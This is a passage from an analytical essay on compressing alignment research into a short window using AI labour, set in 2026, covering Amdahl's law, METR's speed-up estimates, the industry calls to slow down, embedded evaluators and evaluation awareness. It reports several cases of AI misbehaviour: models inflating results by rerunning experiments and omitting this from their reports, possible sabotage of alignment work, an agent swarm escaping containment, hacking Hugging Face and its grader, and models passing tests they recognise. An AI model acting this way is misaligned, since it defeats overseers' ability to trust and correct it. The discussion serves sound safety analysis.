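5. Treat programs that shared results, staff or spies as partly the same case.
6. Calculate the rate for several reasonable reference classes and report the whole range.

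The second rule is the most useful because it is hard to manipulate. Anyone who writes an entry rule today knows how the Manhattan Project ended, and may unconsciously adjust the rule to include or exclude the cases they want. A contract list from 1943 avoids this problem because it was written before anyone knew the outcome.

Detailed case studies would still be worth reading. Sampat accepts that cases not chosen at random have limits, but uses five case studies because they can show how a program had its effects, which patent counts may miss. The story of atabrine, for example, would be hard to find in a table of contracts.

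Even a complete list of funded programs would leave out problems that nobody tried to solve. Bush's first condition for any OSRD project was that it would help win the war, and he preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets because the bomb had a better chance of being ready in time. OSRD's record therefore covers problems that experts had judged could be solved in time. A planner who has to solve one particular problem, and can't switch to an easier one, should expect worse odds than OSRD had.

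## Whether AI researchers change how much fits into a few months

The Manhattan Project and OSRD had to find human researchers, who were often scarcer than money. A company that automated AI research could run as many AI researchers as its chips allowed, day and night. If they also worked much faster than people, they might do several years of ordinary research in six months, and earlier crash programs would be too pessimistic a guide to what a few months allows.

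Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to do a growing share of the work of making later AI safe.

### Cotra's plan

Cotra expects that, by default, nearly all the AI labor at a leading company will go into building better AI. Once crunch time begins, she would move as much of it as possible to protective work. Alignment comes first because everything else depends on it, and each generation of AI would help make the next one safe. AI systems would also find and patch security flaws in power grids and weapons before attackers could use them, speed up defenses against new diseases, and help people negotiate.

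She thinks this is compatible with a pause and could make a pause less all-or-nothing. A company could put anywhere from none to all of its AI labor into further AI research, and change the share as the risks became clearer.

Besides a window of at least six months, the plan needs AI that is good at more than AI research. Cotra describes an unlucky order of events in which the systems become brilliant at making training more efficient while they are still poor at everything else. People would know the window had opened but have little use for the AI's labor. She worries about this more for policy design and moral philosophy than for safety research that resembles ordinary machine learning, where her friends already get large speed-ups. Companies could use the AI's research skills to train it in its weak subjects, though that would use up part of the window.

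People also have to be able to trust what the AI produces. A misaligned system might do alignment research badly on purpose. Cotra points out that it would have a similar reason to sabotage work on biological defenses, since those would make it harder for the system to take over. Checking everything slows the work down, but people who stop checking may hand the AI control. Cotra is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work out of early systems without trusting them completely.

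She thinks the most likely reason the plan would fail is that the companies won't redirect enough labor to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 brilliant researchers might put only 100 of them on it. When Wiblin published the interview, he noted that no company had committed to redirecting a specific fraction of its labor. A law could require this, but somebody would have to define safety research and send in regulators who could recognize it. An agreement among the companies might break antitrust law.

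Outside groups may not be able to fill the gap. The leading company could keep its best systems to itself, or computing could become too expensive for a charity. Cotra suggests that funders hold shares in chip companies, which would gain value as the price of computing rose.

### How much work six months could hold

Suppose a project spends a share *s* of its time on steps that AI can't accelerate, and AI does the rest *k* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

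1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

The part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. A ten-week study might include two weeks of waiting for training runs and eight weeks of coding, analyzing and writing. If AI does the eight weeks of work 30 times as fast, that part takes less than two days. The two weeks of waiting remain, so the study takes about 16 days instead of 70, a speed-up of about 4.4 times rather than 30.

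The table shows how many months of ordinary work would fit into a six-month window:

| Share that AI can't accelerate (s) | Rest 3 times as fast | Rest 30 times as fast | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 180 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 16 | 73 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 26 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 12 | 12 |

When *k* is 30, six months would hold 15 years of work if there were no slow steps. If slow steps take up half the time the work would normally require, six months would hold slightly under 12 months of work, and infinitely fast AI would add less than two weeks to that. Planners should therefore spend at least as much effort studying the slow steps as forecasting how clever the AI will be.

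The slow steps include training a large model, which can take weeks or months, and running experiments on large models, which compete for the same chips. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also cites the need to collect data from real-world experiments. People have to read results and decide what to do about them, and some decisions need political agreement, which can delay a program that is otherwise ready. The swine flu program lost about three months to a dispute over insurance.

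Slow steps can limit how much AI speeds up a project. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, for example, took about nine weeks to reach its first injection and another 40 to get authorization. If AI had eliminated the first nine weeks without shortening the rest, the vaccine would have arrived only about 1.2 times as fast. AI could probably have shortened some of the later paperwork and analysis too, but volunteers would still have had to wait four weeks between doses.

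The formula assumes that people keep working the same way, which they probably wouldn't. They could switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner, which would reduce *s*. With plentiful AI labor, they could also try many ideas in parallel. But faster researchers think of more experiments, and if the number of chips stays the same, each experiment waits longer. The research group Epoch AI has listed over 60 tasks in AI research and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. If somebody added the time researchers spend on each task, planners could estimate *s* instead of guessing it.

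Other models have no fixed ceiling. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing^0.45.

In this model, 30 times as much labor with the same chips gives about 6.5 times the progress, so researchers could do about 39 months of work in six months. More labor always helps, because researchers find better uses for the chips they have. That seems reasonable over several years. Over a few months, people have less time to reorganize their work around a shortage of chips, so Amdahl's law may be the safer guide.

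### How fast is AI research moving now?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and that Cotra has since joined, tried to measure the speed-up at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

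Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) doubts that the result carries over to messier work, because the tests consist mostly of tasks with clear answers.

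METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips for experiments, and that AI's share falls below half once the chips' contribution is counted separately. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but Tadepalli's argument is about the computing used to test ideas. If he is right, a company could not repeat the gain within a few months by adding AI labor alone.

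Anthropic had given a slightly lower figure. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

Counting code gives a larger number that is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, accepts that this does not mean eight times as much research, but his models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. A reader of Kwa's post suggested that teams now test more ideas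 but find good ones about as often as before.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), and the company's index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing and investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its top executives, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight until Google publishes new figures, because it rested on measurements while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview, though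 things may have changed between the two.

OpenAI's data are compatible with both a real speed-up and a shortage of chips. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, as staff used OpenAI's coding agent more and got more computing power. OpenAI expects hard-to-automate tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' time, as Amdahl's law predicts.

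At face value, a factor of two would fit one year of work into six months. That is useful, but far less than the several years the optimistic claim needs. The figure also applies to a period when people still direct the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year.

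### Research without people in charge

AI would have to run whole projects to get the larger numbers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two research questions from papers not yet published, so the AI could not look up the answers. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's incoming data stop resembling its training data.

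For each question, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for chips. The original papers' authors then graded its work as they would a submission to a leading conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the human authors' ideas. But they dropped the ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half their model budget, so more money would not have helped much.

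The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. The reviewer built into the setup rejected every draft, about 15 of them, and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues warn that this reviewer may reject everything, good papers included. If it does, it would be a poor judge for training better AI researchers.

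Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one project with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced much the same failures.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower test by Epoch AI, with a result that a computer could score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to invent a better way of improving a model after its main training. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen that method.

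Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch allowed for how much Sol's technique slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not help. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still fell short of the human method, which suggests that carrying out a good idea is also difficult.

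Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a higher score, and their notes show they knew what this would do. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. A company in a hurry would not know in advance which behavior it would get, so people would have to check everything.

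In November another test gave five models 12 hours each on 25 machine-learning problems, and Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models fell below the target. These results may not hold for long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant skills are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. The tests are good evidence that AI could not replace a research team in the summer of 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2027.

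### Answers that a computer can check

AI did far better in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

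People only had to confirm that the proof's opening statement really was the Riemann hypothesis. A computer checked the rest, so nobody had to read 17 million lines or trust Claude's judgment. AI can now have ideas that eluded people for more than 160 years, at least where it can find out quickly and easily whether an idea works. In Ord's terms, the proof took insight as well as grind. Van Merwijk's doubt that a crash program could produce new concepts on demand therefore looks weaker than it did in 2022.

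Most science has no such check. In a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 637 American and British scientists estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would make them about 1.2 times as productive. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), which reports the survey, concludes that as AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

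Checking can limit how much even a very fast AI speeds up research. Suppose a person needs ten days to produce a result and one day to check it. If AI produces results instantly and people still check them all, each person can handle at most 11 times as many as before. If checking takes five days, because the work is unfamiliar or might be deceptive, each person can handle at most three times as many.

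Alignment is also difficult to check because a model's good behavior on one kind of task can be poor evidence of how it will behave on a new kind. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed in June 2026 about a model at DeepMind that his team had trained to answer factual questions without being racist. When they later trained it to write poetry, it would write horrible racist poems. Irving expects a much larger change when AI becomes better than the people supervising it, and all the evidence so far comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways.

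Some alignment problems do have answers that can be scored. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents, working in parallel, improved methods for training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. The agents outperformed human researchers in a limited comparison. This is the most encouraging result for Cotra's plan because it concerns alignment itself. But in this experiment, a program could grade the agents by measuring how well the strong model performed. With a superintelligence, people might not know the right answers, so they could not calculate the score.

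Irving thinks theoretical work on alignment may be unusually easy to automate. AI could propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. Even a proof that some approach can't work would be useful, because companies could stop pursuing it. Irving has a stake in the idea, since his new organization, Resolution, plans to do this kind of work. But the mathematical results of 2026 support him. The hard part would be writing down a statement whose proof would show something about a real AI system.

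### The same labor on both sides

AI labor brings the danger closer as well as speeding up the research meant to prevent it. Suppose superintelligence is 60 months of ordinary AI progress away. If AI makes both capabilities research and safety research five times as fast, superintelligence arrives in 12 months, and people get 60 months' worth of safety work done in that time, the same amount as without any acceleration. The amount of safety work done before superintelligence therefore depends more on the ratio between the two speeds than on either speed alone.

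Safety research could fall behind if checking slows it more than it slows capabilities research. If steps that AI doesn't speed up take 20% of the time in capabilities research and 50% in safety research, and AI does everything else 30 times as fast, the 60 months of capabilities progress would take less than 14 months. Safety researchers would get about 26 months of work done in that time, less than half of what they would have done without AI. If the two percentages were reversed, they would get about 137 months of work done before capabilities made the same progress. This could happen if better AI depended on very large training runs while safety depended mostly on theory.

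Nobody has measured the two shares. METR's estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks, which are much closer to capabilities research than to alignment. Irving also points out that developers who get a weak model from an experiment can try again, but a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible. Safety researchers therefore have more reason to check their work slowly. For now the unfavorable ratio seems more likely, though more results like those of Wen and colleagues would change that.

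A company can change the ratio by moving labor, which is why Cotra worries so much about whether it will. In her example, a company has 100,000 AI researchers and only 100 of them work on safety. If it moved half of its AI researchers to safety, Greenblatt's formula implies that capabilities research would slow by only about a third, because it would keep the same chips. A 12-month window would become about 18 months. The number of researchers on safety would rise 500-fold, and the same formula implies that safety research would become about 30 times as fast. The estimate for safety is far less reliable, because the new researchers would need chips and people to check their work. But the calculation suggests that a company could greatly expand its safety research while slowing capabilities research by a fairly modest amount.

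That loss might still let a competitor overtake the company, and a large company may be slow to change direction. Cotra would rather see companies steadily raise the share of AI labor they spend on safety as their models improve, to avoid needing a huge jump at the end. Irving would slow AI development now. He adds that even a pause of a few months close to the end would let companies switch to safer training methods that are two to ten times slower, which would be too slow to use in a race.

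## How AI companies and software defenders used the months available in 2026

Nobody has tried the slowdown Irving wants, but AI created two real deadlines in 2026. Organizations that write and run software had to fix flaws in it before attackers could use AI to find them. Then in September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be capable of taking over the internet. By his estimate, AI companies had about that long to prevent it.

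### The race to patch software

In April, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model but withheld it from the public, saying it was too good at finding flaws in software (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Through Project Glasswing, the company gave early access to selected technology firms and maintainers of widely used software so they could find and fix flaws first. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, took the model as proof that AI now mattered to national strategy.

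After someone finds a flaw, a developer has to write and test a fix, and then every organization that uses the program has to install it. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, much as Soviet readers learned about reactor poisoning from a deleted sentence. Organizations that are slow to install the fix may be in more danger than they were before it was published. AI speeds up the search for flaws much more than it speeds up a hospital's checks that a new version won't break its other systems.

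The defenders' head start seems to have lasted about five months. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. If so, most victims lacked precautions that experts already knew about, and early access to a better tool for finding flaws would not have put those precautions in place.

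Hurried patching can also cause failures. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the US. The director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

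### Why HAWK was easy to withdraw

HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check who wrote a message or a program. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published an attack on it on 28 July. Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours while working with one researcher, and usage costs were about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

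The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. If breaking a signature should take 2¹²⁸ steps, halving the strength reduces that to 2⁶⁴ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They could do this so quickly because nobody had deployed it, so they had no devices to update and no customers who depended on it. If banks and phone makers had built HAWK into their products, publishing the attack would have started another patching race, probably a long one.

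### From a warning to an endorsement

The calls to slow AI development began more cautiously on 4 June, when Anthropic wrote that AI might soon build its own successors with little human help and that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing development. It suggested arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few details. It said the leading labs would all have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

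*Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 AI company employees signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask the signers' employers to slow down immediately. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he wanted labs to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

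That summer OpenAI lost control of a swarm of its own agents. According to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations), the agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks, hid what they were doing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to hack the system that graded them. The agents did little economic damage, but Amodei thought a more capable, similarly misaligned swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

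On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress, persuaded by this incident and the acceleration of AI research. Elon Musk agreed within about an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI soon after, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. The statements spanned nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it. He did not propose that they stop training models, and he said progress would "still seem fast". His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. Aschenbrenner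 had said something similar at the time. Amodei now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he said democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, unless China slowed down too.

### What people said and what they did

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic wants the option to slow or pause | None that slowed research |
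| July | Employees ask for tools to pace AI research | None that slowed research |
| 12 September | Heads of four leading labs back a slower pace | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators; OpenAI puts off selling shares to the public |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | No new legal duty |
| 15 October | Anthropic explains its approach to evaluators | METR has started work inside Anthropic |
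| 16 November | OpenAI describes its terms for assessors | OpenAI signs agreements with four groups |
| 22 November | OpenAI's chief scientist proposes common limits | OpenAI publishes a measure of its models' progress |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes five principles for a law | Anthropic reports first voluntary steps |
| 4 December | Anthropic's chief science officer responds on limits | Anthropic publishes the same measure |

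### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to examine models mainly after they were finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do its worst damage inside the company developing it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Embedded evaluators work inside the company during development.

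Anthropic had evaluators in place within five weeks of Amodei's essay. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

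It can require redactions, though. Anthropic cut details from METR's report on Anthropic's research speed, saying they could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on the missing evidence. This is close to Cotra's idea of publishing the pace while hiding the methods, but readers have to trust METR's judgment.

OpenAI took about nine weeks and gave its evaluators less access. Altman had promised them "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* instead describes narrower agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire:

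- Apollo will have six people there for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the plan).
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
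- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's alignment tests.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full results.

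Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The government scientists who oversaw BP had similar trouble getting information from the company.

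*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce's description of its own access supports that conclusion. The timing is also tight, because Apollo's four months cannot end before mid-March 2027, six months after Amodei's warning.

### Measuring the pace

Companies need a way to measure the pace of AI development before they can agree to slow it. In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures describe the company before any coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic would expect them to change if labs coordinated on pacing.

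In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different measure called pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss is lower when it predicts better. Researchers often convert it to perplexity:

perplexity = e^loss.

A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of about 4, which means the model's predictions of the next piece of text are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options.

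Pachocki proposed that each company commit not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. These limits resemble the triggers that Neustadt and Fineberg wanted set in advance for the swine flu program.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's loss curve. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, during which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could obey a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

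A rule that covers AI models based on the computing power used to train them could miss some of the most advanced ones. California's AI transparency law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer operations than that to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Kaplan's charts also show that Anthropic kept improving its models, with nothing like a pause. The charts include unreleased models from August, September and November, and 凤凰网 describes the November model as a marked improvement over Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Amodei's definition of pacing allows progress, and the September model was probably well under way before his essay.

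### What governments required

By early December neither Congress nor the White House had required any company to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea in September because he feared losing ground to China. On 29 September he hosted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). OpenAI announced a range of more autonomous products the same day.

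The existing binding rules mostly concerned disclosure. California, New York and Illinois had passed transparency laws before the September endorsements. The White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development had not become law.

In June, Amodei asked for mandatory outside testing, with government power to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe planes. He later went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He said Anthropic had taken first steps toward following his principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them. Lifland thinks the US should instead pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an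 international slowdown.

### Did the calls serve the companies?

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American in June that he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine. The company had confidentially filed to go public days earlier. He also said Musk "would never slow down", though Musk endorsed slowing down three months later.

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article republished from The Conversation, lists several ways the companies could gain from a slowdown. Slowing down voluntarily might put off a stricter law. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese rivals. The companies could also concentrate on profits and, if their models stopped improving, publicly cite safety as the reason. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow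 down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning they wanted to shape the rules to their own advantage.

Martin replies, in effect, that financial incentives mostly push the other way. AI stocks fell after the September endorsements, and both companies were preparing to sell shares at valuations of over a trillion dollars. OpenAI put off its sale, and Altman gave safety work as the reason. The delay probably cost the company something, though it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

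Given METR's findings and Anthropic's November model, the companies do not appear to have been covering for a plateau. A wish to avoid regulation would explain the White House accord better than it would explain the position of Amodei, who has asked for binding laws since June, although strict laws could still hurt his smaller rivals. Sacks's dare is more useful than guessing at motives. By early December the companies had let in evaluators and published data they used to keep secret, but they had not shown that they were developing AI more slowly. Martin thinks they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Companies that sincerely wanted to slow down might therefore have behaved in much the same way.

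## Where the comparison with AI fails

In the weeks after Amodei's September essay, several writers complained that people were comparing AI with nuclear weapons too readily. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that this habit is misdirecting US policy. She notes that people have compared AI to at least 50 other things, but the bomb has become the dominant comparison, and the US energy secretary has called the present race "Manhattan Project 2".

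Gibbons sees one useful parallel. The head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model, much as an American president can decide alone to launch nuclear weapons. But a released model does its harm later, through people who misuse it, whereas a missile kills within half an hour. Gibbons wants to give the US government space and time to deal with such threats, and a race to build a bomb is a poor guide to doing that.

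The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects to historical analogies more generally. He argues that when people feel uncertain, they turn to history and find stories with reassuring endings, such as the defeat of fascism or the superpowers' management of the arms race. They then underestimate how new their own situation is. This is a good objection to a history made up of successes, which selection bias tends to produce, but a weaker one to studying the 1955 polio vaccine or the Ebola trials, which offer little reassurance.

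*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina) argued in 2019, before the current AI race, that the bomb project had five things AI lacked: settled science, a well-defined problem, an unusual concentration of experts, enormous funding and the fear of Hitler. The point about funding now looks weak. The paper put the project's cost at about $30 billion in today's money, which is roughly what OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking from private investors this autumn. The paper also understated how much physics was left to do, since measurements of plutonium overturned the main bomb design in 1944. Its point about the problem being well defined has held up better.

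### A system that passes its tests

After the Trinity test, everyone involved knew the bomb worked. Bletchley's decrypts came out in readable German, and the oil stopped when BP closed the capping stack. A misaligned AI system, however, might behave just like an aligned one whenever it could tell that people were testing it.

AI systems are already fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. At each of the three large American companies in the study, the newest model did best.

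Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of systems are misaligned, that a test catches 90% of those, and that aligned systems always pass. The chance that a system which passes is misaligned is then

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

Now suppose that 80% of the misaligned systems recognize every test and behave well in it. Only the rest can be caught, so 82% of misaligned systems pass, and the chance becomes

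(0.2 × 0.82) ÷ (0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8) ≈ 17%.

Ten independent tests would reduce the chance to almost nothing in the first case but leave it at about 16.7% in the second, because the systems that recognize one test recognize them all. A flaw shared by all six Covid vaccine candidates would pose the same problem.

However, recognizing a test doesn't have to change what a model does. In robot-control tests with hazardous tasks, *SayDo* (2026) reports that one DeepSeek model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer, then poured as instructed. For this reason, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognition and its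 effect on behavior as separate questions. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they don't specify which kind of awareness they measure. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no consequences.

The contrast with history is also less sharp than the famous endings suggest, because people missed serious dangers then too. Cutter's polio vaccine passed its safety tests with live virus in it, and Kennedy's advisers did not know that nuclear warheads were already in Cuba. With AI, though, testing a larger sample might not help. Regulators could address the vaccine problem after 1955 by requiring larger samples because the live virus was scattered more or less by chance, whereas an AI system might behave differently when it is being tested.

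Researchers may be able to get around this by looking inside the model. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which suppressing the internal signals that go with recognizing a test changed models' safety-related behavior. If this works reliably, developers could check a model without having to disguise the test. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers do not have.

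### What would count as solving alignment?

Groves wanted a bomb that an aircraft could drop before the war ended, and the FDA wanted a vaccine that prevented at least half of cases. Anyone setting up a crash program for alignment would first have to choose among several goals.

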